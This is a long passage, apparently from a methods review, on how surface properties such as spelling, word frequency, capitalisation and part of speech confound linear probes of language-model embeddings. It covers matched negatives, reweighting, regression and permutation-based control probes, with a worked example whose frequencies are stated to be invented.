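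In another task, the network received two tokens and predicted whether one was part of the other, as "ome" is part of "some". Kaushal and Mahowald chose negatives of the same length as the positives, but random vectors still scored 70.03, compared with 86.56 for GPT-J's embeddings. Fragments such as "en" occur inside far more tokens than fragments such as "emies", and matching on length did not remove this difference, so the network could memorise which fragments were usually positive.

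Since these probes were neural networks, their results don't show what a linear probe can detect. MW and JB repeated the letter task on GPT-J with linear probes and got F1 scores close to the earlier ones. They also trained 26 linear probes, one for each possible first letter, and predicted the letter whose probe direction had the highest cosine similarity to the token's embedding. The prediction was correct for about 98.7% of tokens, slightly better than GPT-J's accuracy when prompted for the first letter (96.7%). They appear to have scored the probes on the tokens used for training, so accuracy on new tokens would probably be lower.

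A more recent paper, *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), reports that a linear classifier could not extract the character at a given position from token embeddings. For the first position, this conflicts with MW and JB, who describe an almost identical task as nearly solved. The difference may come from the models or from the stricter test, which held out 10% of the tokens. Researchers should therefore check whether spelling is linearly readable from the embedding matrix they are studying.

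Embeddings could encode spelling partly because tokenizers split related strings in different ways. Kaushal and Mahowald show that GPT's tokenizer keeps " dictionary" whole after a space but splits it into "d" and "ictionary" without one, and splits " dictionaries" into " diction" and "aries". A model can relate all these forms if its embeddings encode the letters in each piece. To test this, they trained word2vec vectors on text from GPT-J's tokenizer and varied the share of words split at random. Letter probes scored 63.23 with no random splits. Splitting 5% of words raised the score to 66.00, but splitting half lowered it to 62.33, perhaps because each token then appeared too rarely in training.

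A probe can learn spelling instead of a concept when the concept's words share a prefix or suffix. For example, the names of many inflammatory diseases end in "-itis", many metals in "-ium" and many occupations in "-er" or "-ist". A probe that detects only the ending could do well on held-out words, even if the split keeps all forms of a word together.

### Leading spaces, capitals and split words

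MW and JB say that linear probes can also detect the number of letters in a token, its capitalisation and whether it begins with a space, though with varying success. They give no scores for these properties. The tokens " dog" and "dog" have an obvious reason to differ, because in the training text " dog" normally follows another word, while "dog" follows a quotation mark, a bracket or a line break, or forms part of a longer word. Capitalised "Dog" occurs mostly at the start of sentences and in titles and names.

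Token form becomes a problem when the researcher looks up positives and negatives in different ways. If the positives are all lower-case words with a leading space and the negatives are a random sample of the vocabulary, a probe can reject many negatives because they lack the space. Names of people, countries and companies nearly always have capitals, so a probe for "country" may partly detect capitalisation unless the negatives are also names.

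The number of tokens in a word is closely tied to its frequency, because tokenizers keep common strings whole. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries and roughly covers words that occurred more than 10,000 times in its training data. A list limited to single tokens therefore leaves out rare words, which can change the concept being probed. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) found that, among cities with more than 100,000 people, 39% of those in North America were single entries in that vocabulary, compared with 27% in Europe and less than 6% on every other continent. The vocabulary included 46 of the United Kingdom's 67 large cities and two of Nigeria's 92. A probe trained on single-token cities would mostly learn about cities that English-language text mentions often.

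Some researchers average the rows of a split word, which keeps rare words on the list but can bring their vectors closer to the average of all rows. If the rows deviate from that overall average in unrelated directions, the mean of k rows lies only about 1/√k as far from it as a single row. With the distances that MW and JB measured in GPT-J, a four-token word would lie about 0.5 from the overall average, compared with about 1.0 for a single token. Its probe score moves toward that of the average row, so the probe may reject the word because it is split into several tokens rather than because it lies outside the concept.

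### Part of speech

Words with the same part of speech fit the same places in a sentence. To predict nouns after "the" and verbs after "to", a model has to treat nouns alike in some respects, so training gives their embedding rows something in common. Papadimitriou and Prince found that distances between input rows reflected part of speech early in training. The correlation peaked and then fell slightly in Pythia-12B, but kept rising in OLMo-7B.

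Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, measured how well a linear probe can read part of speech from Llama-3-8B. They mainly studied a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a small number of active features from a very large set. For comparison, they also fitted probes to the hidden state at layer 30 and to the raw token embeddings at layer 0. The probes had to assign one of 17 part-of-speech labels to words in a collection of annotated English sentences. When the tokenizer split a word, the researchers used its first piece.

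| Vectors | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings (layer 0) | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Hidden states (layer 30) | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Macro F1 is the average F1 across parts of speech, so rare ones count as much as common ones. The token embeddings did as well as the autoencoder and were only four points less accurate than hidden states that include context.

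The 0.88 overstates how well a probe would classify words it has not seen. "The" occurs thousands of times in running text and has the same embedding row each time, so a probe could learn its label in training and repeat it at test time. To check for memorisation, Bondielli and colleagues gave each distinct word a random part of speech and refitted the autoencoder probe, which still reached an accuracy of 0.54 and a macro F1 of 0.42. They conclude that memorisation cannot explain the whole score, but the control does not measure the layer 0 probe's accuracy on unseen words.

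The effect on a concept probe can be large even if part of speech is only partly readable. Animal names are nouns, while a sample of the vocabulary also contains verbs, adjectives, adverbs and fragments. Suppose a share q of the negatives are nouns, and a probe that knows nothing about animals accepts a share r of all nouns and a share f of everything else. Its balanced accuracy on animals and the sampled negatives is

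½ + (1 − q)(r − f)/2

This is the formula for hidden positives, with nouns substituted for the hidden positives. With r = 0.9, f = 0.1 and q = 0.4, the probe scores 0.74. If every negative is a noun, q is 1 and the score falls to 0.5. If an animal probe scores 0.85 against the mixed vocabulary, much of its lead over chance may therefore come from animals being nouns. But as with frequency in the three-axis example, subtracting 0.74 from 0.85 does not give the animal part of the score.

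Restricting the negatives to nouns doesn't fully control for part of speech, because many English words have more than one. "Duck" and "bear" are verbs as well as animals, and each form has one row in the embedding matrix for all its uses. Bondielli and colleagues found that features for verbs often activated on nouns, and gave "drink" as an example of a word that can be either.

Part of speech also overlaps with spelling. Kaushal and Mahowald note that about 12% of American English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do. They trained letter probes that received only a token's predicted part of speech and name type. With labels from a tagger built on GPT-J's embeddings, these probes had an average F1 of 61.24, compared with 49.68 for the control. They did best on "s", the usual plural ending. Grammar explains some, but not most, of the spelling information in the embeddings. Negatives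 matched on part of speech will therefore often resemble the positives more closely in their endings too.

### Normalising the vectors

Researchers often divide each vector by its norm before fitting a probe, so that all vectors have length 1. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, cite a 2017 book by Goldberg for the claim that this removes frequency information from many kinds of word embedding. However, normalizing leaves the frequency information in the vector's direction and removes only what is in the norm.

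Suppose two words both have a value of 3 on a meaning axis, but the rare word has a value of 1 on a frequency axis and the common word has 3. Dividing each vector by its norm turns (3, 1) into (0.95, 0.32) and (3, 3) into (0.71, 0.71). The frequency difference now also appears on the meaning axis, where the words were identical before, so a probe can use either axis to tell them apart.

In these experiments, an embedding's direction varies with word frequency. Wilson and Schakel's pseudowords pointed in different directions depending on their frequency, although their contexts were the same. They also cite 2015 experiments by Schnabel and colleagues, in which a logistic regression classifier given only the directions of word2vec embeddings could separate very rare words from all others. For language models, the best evidence since then comes from Papadimitriou and Prince, who measured the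 distance between two rows by comparing the rank order of their coordinates. Multiplying a row by a positive number leaves that order unchanged, so the measure doesn't depend on the row's length. Frequency rank still became more visible as training went on. Normalising would change little for the untied input rows that Lopardo and colleagues examined, because the norms were already nearly equal.

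Klubička and Kelleher tested how much information the norm holds by replacing each vector's norm with a random one. They avoided ordinary normalisation because it equalises only one kind of norm. Dividing by the square root of the summed squares leaves differences in the sum of absolute values. They averaged GloVe vectors over whole sentences and trained neural network probes on ten tasks. For predicting sentence length, randomising the norms lowered AUC only from 0.948 to 0.938, while randomising the directions and keeping the norms lowered it to 0.548. They did not probe for word frequency, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that removing the norm usually lowers a probe's performance only slightly.

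Deleting the direction a probe finds for a surface property goes further than normalising, but it can also leave much of the information behind. MW and JB took each GPT-J token's embedding and removed the probe direction for the token's first letter. For 74.4% of tokens, the correct letter's probe still had the highest cosine similarity of the 26, often because its similarity was now zero while all the others were negative. In a sample of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-J itself still gave the correct first letter for about 94.5%. If frequency is spread over several directions in the same way, deleting one of them won't stop a concept probe from picking up frequency. Choosing negatives that are about as common as the positives is a more direct remedy, because it removes the difference from the word lists and the researcher doesn't need to know where the embeddings encode it.

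## Building a matched set of negatives

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have matched word lists for decades. Comparing animate and inanimate nouns proves little if the animate ones are also more common. Matching gets harder with each additional property that might matter. Cutler (1981) asked in the subtitle of *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance* whether anyone would still be able to run psycholinguistic experiments in 1990.

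Software now does much of the searching. Match picks the best-matching items from longer candidate lists, usually within minutes according to MRC CBU, the research unit that distributes it. SOS, which Armstrong, Watson and Plaut introduced in *SOS! An algorithm and software for the stochastic optimization of stimuli* (2012), starts from a random selection and improves it by swapping words. In *LexOPS* (2020), Taylor, Beith and Sereno describe a package for the programming language R that builds lists one word at a time. They tried it on four published experiments, one of which had controlled 12 properties with 38 words per condition. The package's lists were at least as closely matched as the originals on every property.

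Checking every possible selection is rarely practical. Kiss, Gorman and van Santen (2021), in *Group-matching algorithms for subjects and items*, calculate that two groups of 20 allow more than a trillion choices of which items to keep, and that checking them all at 1,000 per second would take over 34 years. Matching is usually easier for a probe researcher, because the positives are fixed and the vocabulary offers tens of thousands of candidates.

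### The procedure

The *LexOPS Walkthrough* (2025) explains that LexOPS works with any table of items and their properties, so a researcher can give it a table of tokens. Its method has six steps when adapted to a probe.

1. List the eligible tokens. These are whole words in the same language and token form as the positives, minus every word that belongs to the concept.
2. Measure each property in the same way for the positives and the eligible tokens.
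3. Set a rule for each property. Exact matching suits part of speech, capitals and leading spaces. For frequency, the researcher can set a tolerance, or divide the scale into bins and draw as many negatives from each bin as it has positives.
4. Take the positives in random order. For each one, find the unused tokens that satisfy every rule, and draw one of them.
5. Compare the two finished lists on every property, and tighten the rules if the lists still differ.
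6. Repeat the draw with new random seeds.

In step 4, the researcher can draw at random from the tokens within tolerance or take the nearest one. Taking the nearest gives closer pairs but requires a single distance, which researchers usually get by dividing each property by its standard deviation and combining the differences. A random draw gives a different list each time, which makes step 6 possible.

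Drawing negatives without replacement prevents one word from being matched to several positives. Each positive and its match should also stay on the same side of the train/test split. Otherwise, the positives and negatives may be balanced overall but not within the test set.

Even when word lists are matched, the particular words drawn can change a result a great deal. In *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues (2019) used data on how accurately people recognised 1,081 spoken words in noise. In the full dataset, words with many similar-sounding neighbours were harder to recognise. The researchers drew 5,000 pairs of 50-word lists, one with many neighbours and one with few, and kept the average frequencies within 0.05 standard deviations of each other. Only 54% of the draws showed a significant effect. By choosing words after looking at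 the accuracy data, they could also build matched lists that showed a strong effect in either direction. A probe researcher should therefore fix the matching rules before seeing any scores, and report the mean and spread over many draws.

### Which counts and which tags

The most relevant frequency is the token's own count in the model's tokenized training text, because training changes a token's row according to how often that token occurs. A word count usually combines " dog", "dog" and "Dog", which have separate rows, and it misses cases where the token is part of a longer word.

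Researchers can count tokens directly for models such as OLMo, whose developers publish the training data. For other models, they can run the model's tokenizer on a large sample of similar text. Ready-made word counts are a weaker substitute. *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (Apidianaki and Garí Soler, 2021) used Google Ngrams, a table of counts from web text, to approximate the frequency of words such as "all" and "most" in a study of BERT. LexOPS includes counts from subtitles and the British National Corpus, which contain little of the code and web text in a modern training set.

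Whatever the source, the counts should go on a logarithmic scale, since 100 extra occurrences matter more for a rare word than for a common one. LexOPS uses the Zipf scale:

Zipf = log₁₀(occurrences per billion words)

A word that occurs 10,000 times per billion words has a Zipf value of 4. Taylor and colleagues use a tolerance of ±0.2 in their examples, so a match for this word can occur between about 6,300 and 15,800 times per billion.

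LexOPS labels each word with its most common part of speech in a corpus, so it treats a word that is a noun in 55% of its uses the same as one that is always a noun. A researcher can instead run a tagger on whole sentences, record the share of each token's uses that are nouns, and match on that share. "Duck" would then be matched with a word that is also sometimes a verb. A simpler option is to exclude every token that is a noun in less than, say, 90% of its uses, but this removes "duck" and "bear" from the positives.

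### Six animals and twelve candidates

The next example uses real words, but all the frequencies are invented. The positives are six animal names. The twelve candidates are

- nouns: "car" (frequency 5.1 on the Zipf scale), "table" (4.7), "pillow" (4.3), "bottle" (4.0), "kettle" (3.5), "ladle" (3.1), "accordion" (2.9), "lacquer" (2.4) and "trellis" (2.2)
- other words: "quickly" (4.9), "vague" (3.6) and "hesitate" (3.5)

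A match must be a noun, within 0.2 of the animal's frequency and within one letter of its length.

| Animal | Frequency (invented) | Letters | Candidates within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 5.0 | 3 | car |
| horse | 4.8 | 5 | table |
| rabbit | 4.1 | 6 | bottle, pillow |
| spider | 3.9 | 6 | bottle |
| otter | 3.2 | 5 | ladle |
| crocodile | 3.4 | 9 | none |

The order in which the animals are matched matters. If "rabbit" is matched first with its nearest neighbour, "bottle", then "spider" has no match left. Starting with the animals that have the fewest candidates pairs "spider" with "bottle" and "rabbit" with "pillow".

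"Crocodile" has no match, whatever order the words are matched in. "Kettle" is close enough in frequency but three letters too short, and "accordion" has the right length but is too rare. The researcher can drop "crocodile", accept one of these two, or search a larger pool. *Stimulus selection*, a guide to the R package anticlust, recommends a larger pool because it allows more matches.

To compare the options, the researcher calculates the standardised mean difference for each property:

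SMD = (m₊ − m₋) / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the property's means among the positives and the negatives, and s₊ and s₋ are the corresponding standard deviations. Many medical researchers consider the groups balanced if the absolute value is below 0.1, and some accept values up to 0.25. The first row of the table shows words drawn without matching: "bottle", "hesitate", "lacquer", "quickly", "trellis" and "vague".

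| Negatives | Mean frequency, animals / negatives | SMD | Mean letters, animals / negatives | SMD | Nouns among negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched draw | 4.07 / 3.43 | 0.72 | 5.7 / 6.7 | −0.64 | 3 of 6 |
| Matched, "crocodile" dropped | 4.20 / 4.24 | −0.05 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 0 | 5 of 5 |
| Matched, with "kettle" | 4.07 / 4.12 | −0.07 | 5.7 / 5.2 | 0.31 | 6 of 6 |
| Matched, with "accordion" | 4.07 / 4.02 | 0.06 | 5.7 / 5.7 | 0 | 6 of 6 |

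(All frequencies invented.)

"Accordion" is the better compromise. Its pair breaks the frequency rule, but the lists as a whole stay within 0.1 of each other on both properties, and the researcher keeps all six animals.

Under the Gaussian model, a probe that uses only one property scores at most Φ(SMD/2). This limit is 0.64 for frequency in the unmatched draw, 0.55 at the SMD threshold of 0.25 and 0.52 at the threshold of 0.1. Small differences can add up, so a probe that uses five uncorrelated properties, each with an SMD of 0.1, can score 0.54.

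Two lists can have the same average frequency but different spreads, so equal means are not quite enough. In the tied OLMo-1B table, for example, norms rise with frequency and then fall, so negatives that are half very common and half very rare could match the animals' average frequency but have shorter vectors. Comparing standard deviations or matching within frequency bins guards against this.

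### Why a significance test cannot confirm a match

Many psycholinguists check a match with a t-test and call the lists matched if p is above 0.05. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, surveyed *Brain & Language* articles from 2011 to 2013 and found 86 that reported known properties of the stimuli or participants, such as word frequency. Of these, 58 included significance tests on those properties, and in 47 of the 58 the researchers took a non-significant result as evidence of a match.

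The unmatched draw in the example would pass this check. A t-test on its six animals and six negatives gives p = 0.24 for frequency and p = 0.30 for length, although the lists differ by 0.72 and 0.64 standard deviations. With so few words, the test can detect only very large differences. Two lists of 20 words can differ by up to 0.64 standard deviations without reaching significance, which is enough for a classifier that uses only frequency to score 0.63. With 5,000 words in each list, even a harmless difference of 0.04 standard deviations would be significant.

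Sassenhagen and Alday also object that a t-test uses a sample to draw conclusions about a wider population, such as all animate nouns, whereas the researcher needs to know whether the words on these two lists differ. The researcher has measured every word on both lists, so no inference is needed. They recommend reporting means, standard deviations and standardised differences instead.

Some matching software has the same weakness. Kiss and colleagues' algorithms remove items until every test's p-value exceeds a threshold, such as 0.2 or 0.5. The unmatched draw already passes at 0.2 on frequency and length. Removing words also tends to raise p simply because fewer remain, though the algorithms are designed to keep as many as possible.

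A researcher who wants to generalise beyond the listed words can use an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a stated margin. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends setting the margin in advance, because someone who has already seen the data can adjust it to fit them.

### Words without a match and matches that remove too much

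Very common positives are hard to match because few words are as common. Under Zipf's law, a tolerance of ±0.2 around the word at rank r covers about 0.95r words. That is roughly 9,500 words at rank 10,000, but only eight others at rank 10. If one word in 20 also has the right length and part of speech, the word at rank 10,000 has hundreds of possible matches and the word at rank 10 probably has none. Very long positives, like "crocodile" in the example, are also hard to match because few words are as long.

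Dropping the unmatched positives changes the concept being probed as well as the sample size. Kiss and colleagues cite Jarrold and Brock (2004), who warn that if researchers match autistic participants with others on IQ, they may keep only the autistic people with very high IQs, and their results may not apply to the rest. Similarly, if the negatives for a disease probe are common household objects, matching on frequency might keep "flu" and "cancer" but drop most of the diseases that only doctors write about. The researcher should list the dropped words and limit the claim to those that remain.

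Matching can also remove part of the concept itself. Epidemiologists use the term overmatching for matching on a variable that is irrelevant to the outcome or affected by the condition under study. Matching on vector norm is a likely example for word probes, because Wilson and Schakel's word2vec vectors were longer for words with more distinctive contexts. If animal names appear in more distinctive contexts than most nouns, matching on norm would select negatives that also have distinctive contexts, and the probe would lose a difference in usage that may be part of the concept. Frequency, length and token form are safer to match on, because the researcher can measure them without the vectors under test.

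Spelling is harder to match, because nearly all words ending in "-itis" name diseases. Requiring negatives with the same ending would leave almost no candidates. The researcher could instead leave the "-itis" names out of the test set, to test whether the probe recognises diseases whose names lack that ending.

Matching does not balance properties that nobody measured. In the worked example, the final negatives are "car", "table", "pillow", "bottle", "ladle" and "accordion". They match the animals on frequency, length and part of speech, but all are man-made objects. A probe could separate the two lists by detecting living things, and the balance table would not show it. A larger random draw of nouns would include words like "justice", and the probe could then use the difference between concrete and abstract words. LexOPS includes concreteness ratings for about 37,000 words. Calculating the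 SMD for a property like this that was not used in the matching is an easy way to look for hidden imbalance.

Each additional property to match on reduces the number of candidates and excludes words that have no data for that property. Taylor and colleagues mention one set of familiarity ratings that covers only 2,311 words, so matching on it would exclude most of a language model's vocabulary.

### Reweighting and regression

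Reweighting keeps all the negatives but counts some more than others. The weight for each frequency bin is

weight = share of positives in the bin / share of negatives in the bin

Suppose half the animal names are common and half are rare, while 100 of 1,000 negatives are common and 900 are rare. Each common negative gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each rare one 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, so the two groups count equally. The researcher must use the same weights when calculating the share of negatives that the probe rejects.

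Unequal weights make the list less informative than its length suggests. A standard estimate of its effective size is (Σw)²/Σw², which here gives 360 words instead of 1,000. That is still more than the 50 negatives that one-to-one matching would keep with 50 animals. Reweighting is therefore attractive when the negatives cover the same range as the positives but in different proportions. It can't help where a bin contains positives but no negatives. Similarly, the workshop slides *Matching with R* state that matching handles partial overlap very well, while weighting or regression may be better when imbalance is the only problem.

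Matching on many properties at once would need a huge number of bins. A propensity score reduces the properties to one number, the estimated probability that a word is a positive given only its surface properties. The researcher can then match or weight words by that score. Huber, Dietrich and colleagues (2017) applied this method to experimental materials in *Using propensity score matching to construct experimental stimuli*. Kiss and colleagues point out that two items with the same score can be quite different. A short, rare word may get the same score as a long, common one, so some researchers also require matched words to be close on each property.

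Regression removes the properties from the vectors instead of changing the word lists. The researcher fits a linear regression that predicts each coordinate of the vectors from log frequency, length and part of speech, subtracts the predictions, and trains the probe on what is left. This uses every word, but it can also subtract part of the concept. Suppose animals average 1 on a meaning axis and an equal number of other words average 0. The animals' log frequency is also higher by two within-class standard deviations, but frequency is unrelated to the meaning axis within each class. A regression of the meaning axis on log frequency across all the words still has a slope of 0.25 per within-class standard deviation, because the animals are higher on both. Subtracting the prediction reduces the gap between the classes from 1 to 0.5.

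Fitting the regression within each class avoids this loss. But a straight line can't remove a curved relationship, such as norms that rise and then fall with frequency, and regression has to extrapolate when the two lists barely overlap.

Sassenhagen and Alday advise researchers to match as well as is reasonable and then also include the remaining differences as covariates in the analysis. A probe researcher can do this without altering the vectors, by fitting a second logistic regression to the held-out words:

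log-odds(animal) = a + b × probe score + c × log frequency + d × length

If b stays well above zero, the probe's score helps identify animals beyond what frequency and length can do in this simple form. Liben-Nowell and colleagues found that adding covariates helps even on balanced lists. A plain t-test missed true effects two to three times as often as regression on the same words. However, they created their groups by splitting a continuous property in half, which wastes information. Membership in a concept such as "animal" doesn't require such a split.

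### Matching hard negatives

To match hard negatives, the researcher changes only the first step, restricting the eligible tokens to plant names, for example. This shrinks the pool from tens of thousands of words to a few dozen. With 177 animals and 47 plants, as in the database that Rodriguez and colleagues used, at least 130 animals would have no partner. It is easier to start from the shorter list and find an animal for each plant. Adding other neighbouring categories, such as fungi and body parts, enlarges the pool.

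Phrases are easier to match closely than single words because positives and negatives can share a word, which isn't possible when probing single embedding rows. To test whether BERT's vectors distinguish typical properties from others, Apidianaki and Garí Soler used the same noun in positives and negatives, as in "red strawberry" and "rotten strawberry", with equal numbers of each. The noun's frequency and length therefore couldn't separate the classes. But when they had too few negatives, they added the most frequent phrases from a web corpus. Phrase frequency could still have separated the classes, because people seldom write down typical properties, such as a banana being yellow.

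When the rules leave too few hard negatives, they should be relaxed in the training set first, and the best-matched words should go into the test set. If the test lists are balanced on frequency, a probe that learned to use frequency gains nothing from it and will probably score lower. A loosely matched training set is therefore more likely to understate the result than to inflate it.

After that, the researcher can require only that the lists balance as a whole, not that every pair be close, as with "crocodile" and "accordion". If there are still too few words, the researcher can usually loosen the tolerance for length before the one for frequency, because there is stronger evidence that embeddings encode frequency. Match lets the user set such priorities as weights, according to the MRC CBU Language Wiki's *Match* page. Capitals and leading spaces should still match exactly, since most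 common words have a token in the required form. The researcher should drop the related-category requirement last, because without it the negatives are no longer hard.

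## Control probes: how much surface properties explain

Matching the negatives changes the task, because the probe no longer has to reject digits, surnames or word fragments. To leave the task unchanged, the researcher can keep the original probe and its negatives, and train a second probe, the control, under conditions in which the concept can't improve its score. The control probe's score estimates how well a probe could do on the same task through surface properties, memorisation or luck.

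A control probe doesn't stop the original probe from using frequency or token form, so it can't fix a bad word list. But it doesn't require dropping any words, and it works even for positives like "crocodile" that have no good matching negative.

### Three controls for 35 WordNet categories

He et al. ran 35 WordNet probes, with three controls, on the readout matrix of Pythia-160M. The probes used all other vocabulary rows as negatives. They ran both the probes and the controls at 32 checkpoints, from random initialization to the end of training at step 143,000.

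The metadata-only probe uses six surface properties of each token instead of its readout row: the log of its count in a sample of text (not the model's training data), its length in characters, the norm of its row, whether it begins with a space, whether it is a special token, and its class, such as lower-case letters, digits or punctuation. If this probe scores well, those properties are enough to predict which tokens belong to the category. Only the norm changes during training, so the probe can do well even at step 0, when the rows are random numbers.

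The matched random category replaces the positives with meaningless ones:

1. Sort the vocabulary into bins by the same six properties.
2. Count how many of the category's tokens fall into each bin.
3. Draw that many tokens at random from each bin, relaxing the match if a bin is empty.
4. Label the drawn tokens as positives and all other tokens as negatives, then fit and score a probe on the readout rows as before.
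5. Repeat with new draws, 20 times in all.

The drawn tokens are about as common, as long and as often capitalised as the real ones, but they have no meaning in common. A probe can score above 0.5 on them only by luck or by using surface properties that the rows encode. Random lists like those Sutton and Cristianini drew aren't matched for frequency, so they don't show how much a probe gains from it.

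For the third control, He and colleagues kept the vocabulary in its bins and shuffled the labels within each bin, again 20 times. For example, if a bin contains 600 tokens and 12 of them are animals, then after the shuffle a random 12 of the 600 have the label "animal".

The shuffle is almost the same control as the matched random category, since assigning 12 labels at random among 600 tokens is the same as drawing 12 tokens at random. The main difference is that a shuffle can return a label to a real animal by chance. He and colleagues report the two controls separately, but a category that beats one would usually beat the other, so passing both is only slightly stronger evidence than passing one.

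*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to hidden states. Its probes predict whether a state taken from a chain of reasoning will work when patched into another run of the model. States from early in the chain work more often, so the researchers built a control by shuffling the labels among states at the same position. A probe that relied on position alone would score no better than this control, but the real probes beat it by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

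### How far the categories beat the controls

The median balanced accuracy of He and colleagues' probes rose from 0.499 at step 0 to 0.874 at the end of training. From step 512 onward, it was higher than the median of the metadata-only probes, which had predicted some categories well from early on.

For the other two controls, He and colleagues took the 95th percentile of each set of 20 scores and used the larger of the two as the category's threshold. At step 512, 33 of the 35 categories were above their thresholds, and by step 1000 all 35 were. The median accuracy exceeded the median threshold by 0.170 at step 512 and by 0.272 at the end, so the final median threshold was about 0.60.

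Surface properties explain only part of the gap between 0.50 and 0.60. The threshold is near the top of the 20 scores, so chance raises it somewhat. An average category has about 93 positive tokens in its test set, and chance variation in a test of that size would put the 95th percentile roughly 0.04 above the average score.

Surface properties alone could, however, score higher than 0.60. The positives all have the form of whole words, and by Papadimitriou and Prince's count about 45% of the vocabulary does not. A rule that accepted every token with that form would have a balanced accuracy of about 0.72. A probe trained on a matched random category has to find this rule in 768 dimensions from fewer than 200 unrelated positives, and much of what it learns will be chance features of those tokens. The metadata-only probe has few inputs, so it should find the rule easily. It may therefore be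 the stricter control for categories with few tokens.

A control still needs the same number of positives as the real category, even though more positives would make such rules easier to find. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes on hidden states to detect whether a model has trained on a benchmark's questions, requires this because a probe's accuracy depends on its sample size. A random category with twice as many tokens as the real one could score higher for that reason alone.

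### The limit of 20 permutations

A permutation test asks how often a meaningless category does as well as the real one. If b of m random draws reach the real score, the usual estimate is

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

The real labelling counts as one of the possible labellings, so p can never be zero. With 20 draws, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048. A category that beats all 20 draws by 0.01 has the same p as one that beats them by 0.40.

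That is weak evidence for any one category. Correcting for 35 tests at the 5% level usually means requiring p to be at most 0.05/35, or 1/700, which takes at least 699 draws. A meaningless category would also exceed the 95th percentile of 20 scores nearly 10% of the time, rather than 5%, because the usual calculation puts that percentile just above the second-highest score. If all 35 categories were meaningless, about three would pass by chance.

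The evidence is strong for the 35 categories as a group, however, because chance can explain about three passes but not 35. He et al. treat these two controls as a check for confounds rather than a precise test.

He and colleagues could have got smaller p-values with about the same amount of computing by running more draws at the final checkpoint alone. Their two controls, with 20 draws for each of 35 categories at 32 checkpoints, took 44,800 probes. For the same controls and categories, 700 draws at the final checkpoint would have taken 49,000 probes. They needed the earlier checkpoints because they wanted to know when the categories emerged, but a researcher who studies only a finished model does not need them.

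*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses more draws for a probe on hidden states with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples. The researchers shuffled the labels 200 times per layer, which allows a p-value as low as 0.005, and reran the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty, after each shuffle.

Refitting the probe for each permutation is essential. Keeping the fitted probe and resampling only the test items takes less computation, but it ignores how much the probe would vary with different data. *Excess Separability* compares the two methods on simulated data with no true effect. Resampling only the test items produced false positives in 3.0% to 8.7% of cases, compared with 2.0% to 2.5% for permutation with refitting.

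### Variants of the same word

He and colleagues at first assigned each token to the training or test set independently, so " dog" could be in one and "Dog" in the other. Of the 3,249 positive test tokens across all categories, 1,199 (37%) had a variant in the training set. They then repeated the probes with a lemma-grouped split, in which tokens that were identical after removing the leading space and converting to lower case all went on the same side. They applied this grouping to the whole vocabulary.

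| | Split by token | Lemma-grouped split |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test tokens with a variant in training | 37% | none |
| Median balanced accuracy, step 0 | 0.499 | 0.500 |
| Median balanced accuracy, end of training | 0.874 | 0.841 |
| Categories above both thresholds, step 512 | 33 of 35 | 32 of 35 |
| Categories above both thresholds, step 1000 | 35 of 35 | 34 of 35 |

(The thresholds in both columns come from the split by token. He and colleagues did not rerun the controls with the lemma-grouped split.)

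The median fell by only 0.033, and the sharp rise early in training hardly changed. But one category, nouns for relations, scored 0.500 at every checkpoint. Its 24 tokens are spellings of only 14 words, and He et al. conclude that its earlier success came entirely from these spelling variants. Even so, the category had beaten both controls in the split by token.

The controls did not reveal the effect of spelling variants because their tokens were drawn individually. A real category contains " dog", "Dog" and "DOG" together, but a random draw seldom picks two spellings of the same word. Suppose a category has 280 tokens, the draw is from 25,000 word-like tokens, and each has three other spellings. Only about 2% of the random test tokens would have a variant in training, compared with 37% of the category's test tokens. A probe that recognised only variants of its training words would accept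 37% of the positives and reject almost all the negatives, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. The median threshold was 0.60, so even a meaningless list of words could have passed if it included all their spellings.

Drawing whole words with all their variants for the random category, and using the lemma-grouped split for both the real and the control probes, would fix this. Random draws contain so few variants that the missing control scores would probably be close to the ones He and colleagues already have. If so, their comparison of lemma-grouped accuracies with the old thresholds, which 34 of 35 categories pass from step 1000 onward, is better evidence than the original comparison.

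The probe's failure on nouns for relations doesn't show that the readout rows lack the category. The probe trained on about nine words and was tested on five, which is too few to find a broad and abstract concept. In the larger Pythia-1B, the lemma-grouped split lowered the final median by 0.060, nearly twice as much as in Pythia-160M, and again one category never rose above chance. He et al. ran none of the three controls on that model.

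### Animals, nouns and dictionary words

Of the 35 categories, 23 contain nouns, nine contain verbs, two contain adjectives and one contains adverbs. Part of speech was not among the six matched properties, so a matched random category for "animal" is a mixture of nouns, verbs, adjectives and names, while the real animals are all nouns. If the readout rows encode part of speech, the animal probe can use it and the control can't. The adverb category contains all adverbs, so it is defined entirely by part of speech.

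Beating a meaningless token set therefore does not show that a probe can tell animals from other nouns, though He and colleagues do not discuss this. The invented probe that accepted most nouns but contained no information about animals scored 0.74 against a mixed vocabulary, far above a threshold of 0.60.

Words in a real category may share properties besides part of speech that words in a random category lack. WordNet lists English dictionary words, whereas tokens made of ordinary letters also include surnames, French and German words, and variable names from computer code. A probe could therefore do better on a real category than on a random one partly by detecting dictionary English.

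The researcher can easily narrow both gaps by adding part of speech to the bins, so that the random category for "animal" consists of random nouns, and by drawing only from words in WordNet. The original probe and its negatives stay the same.

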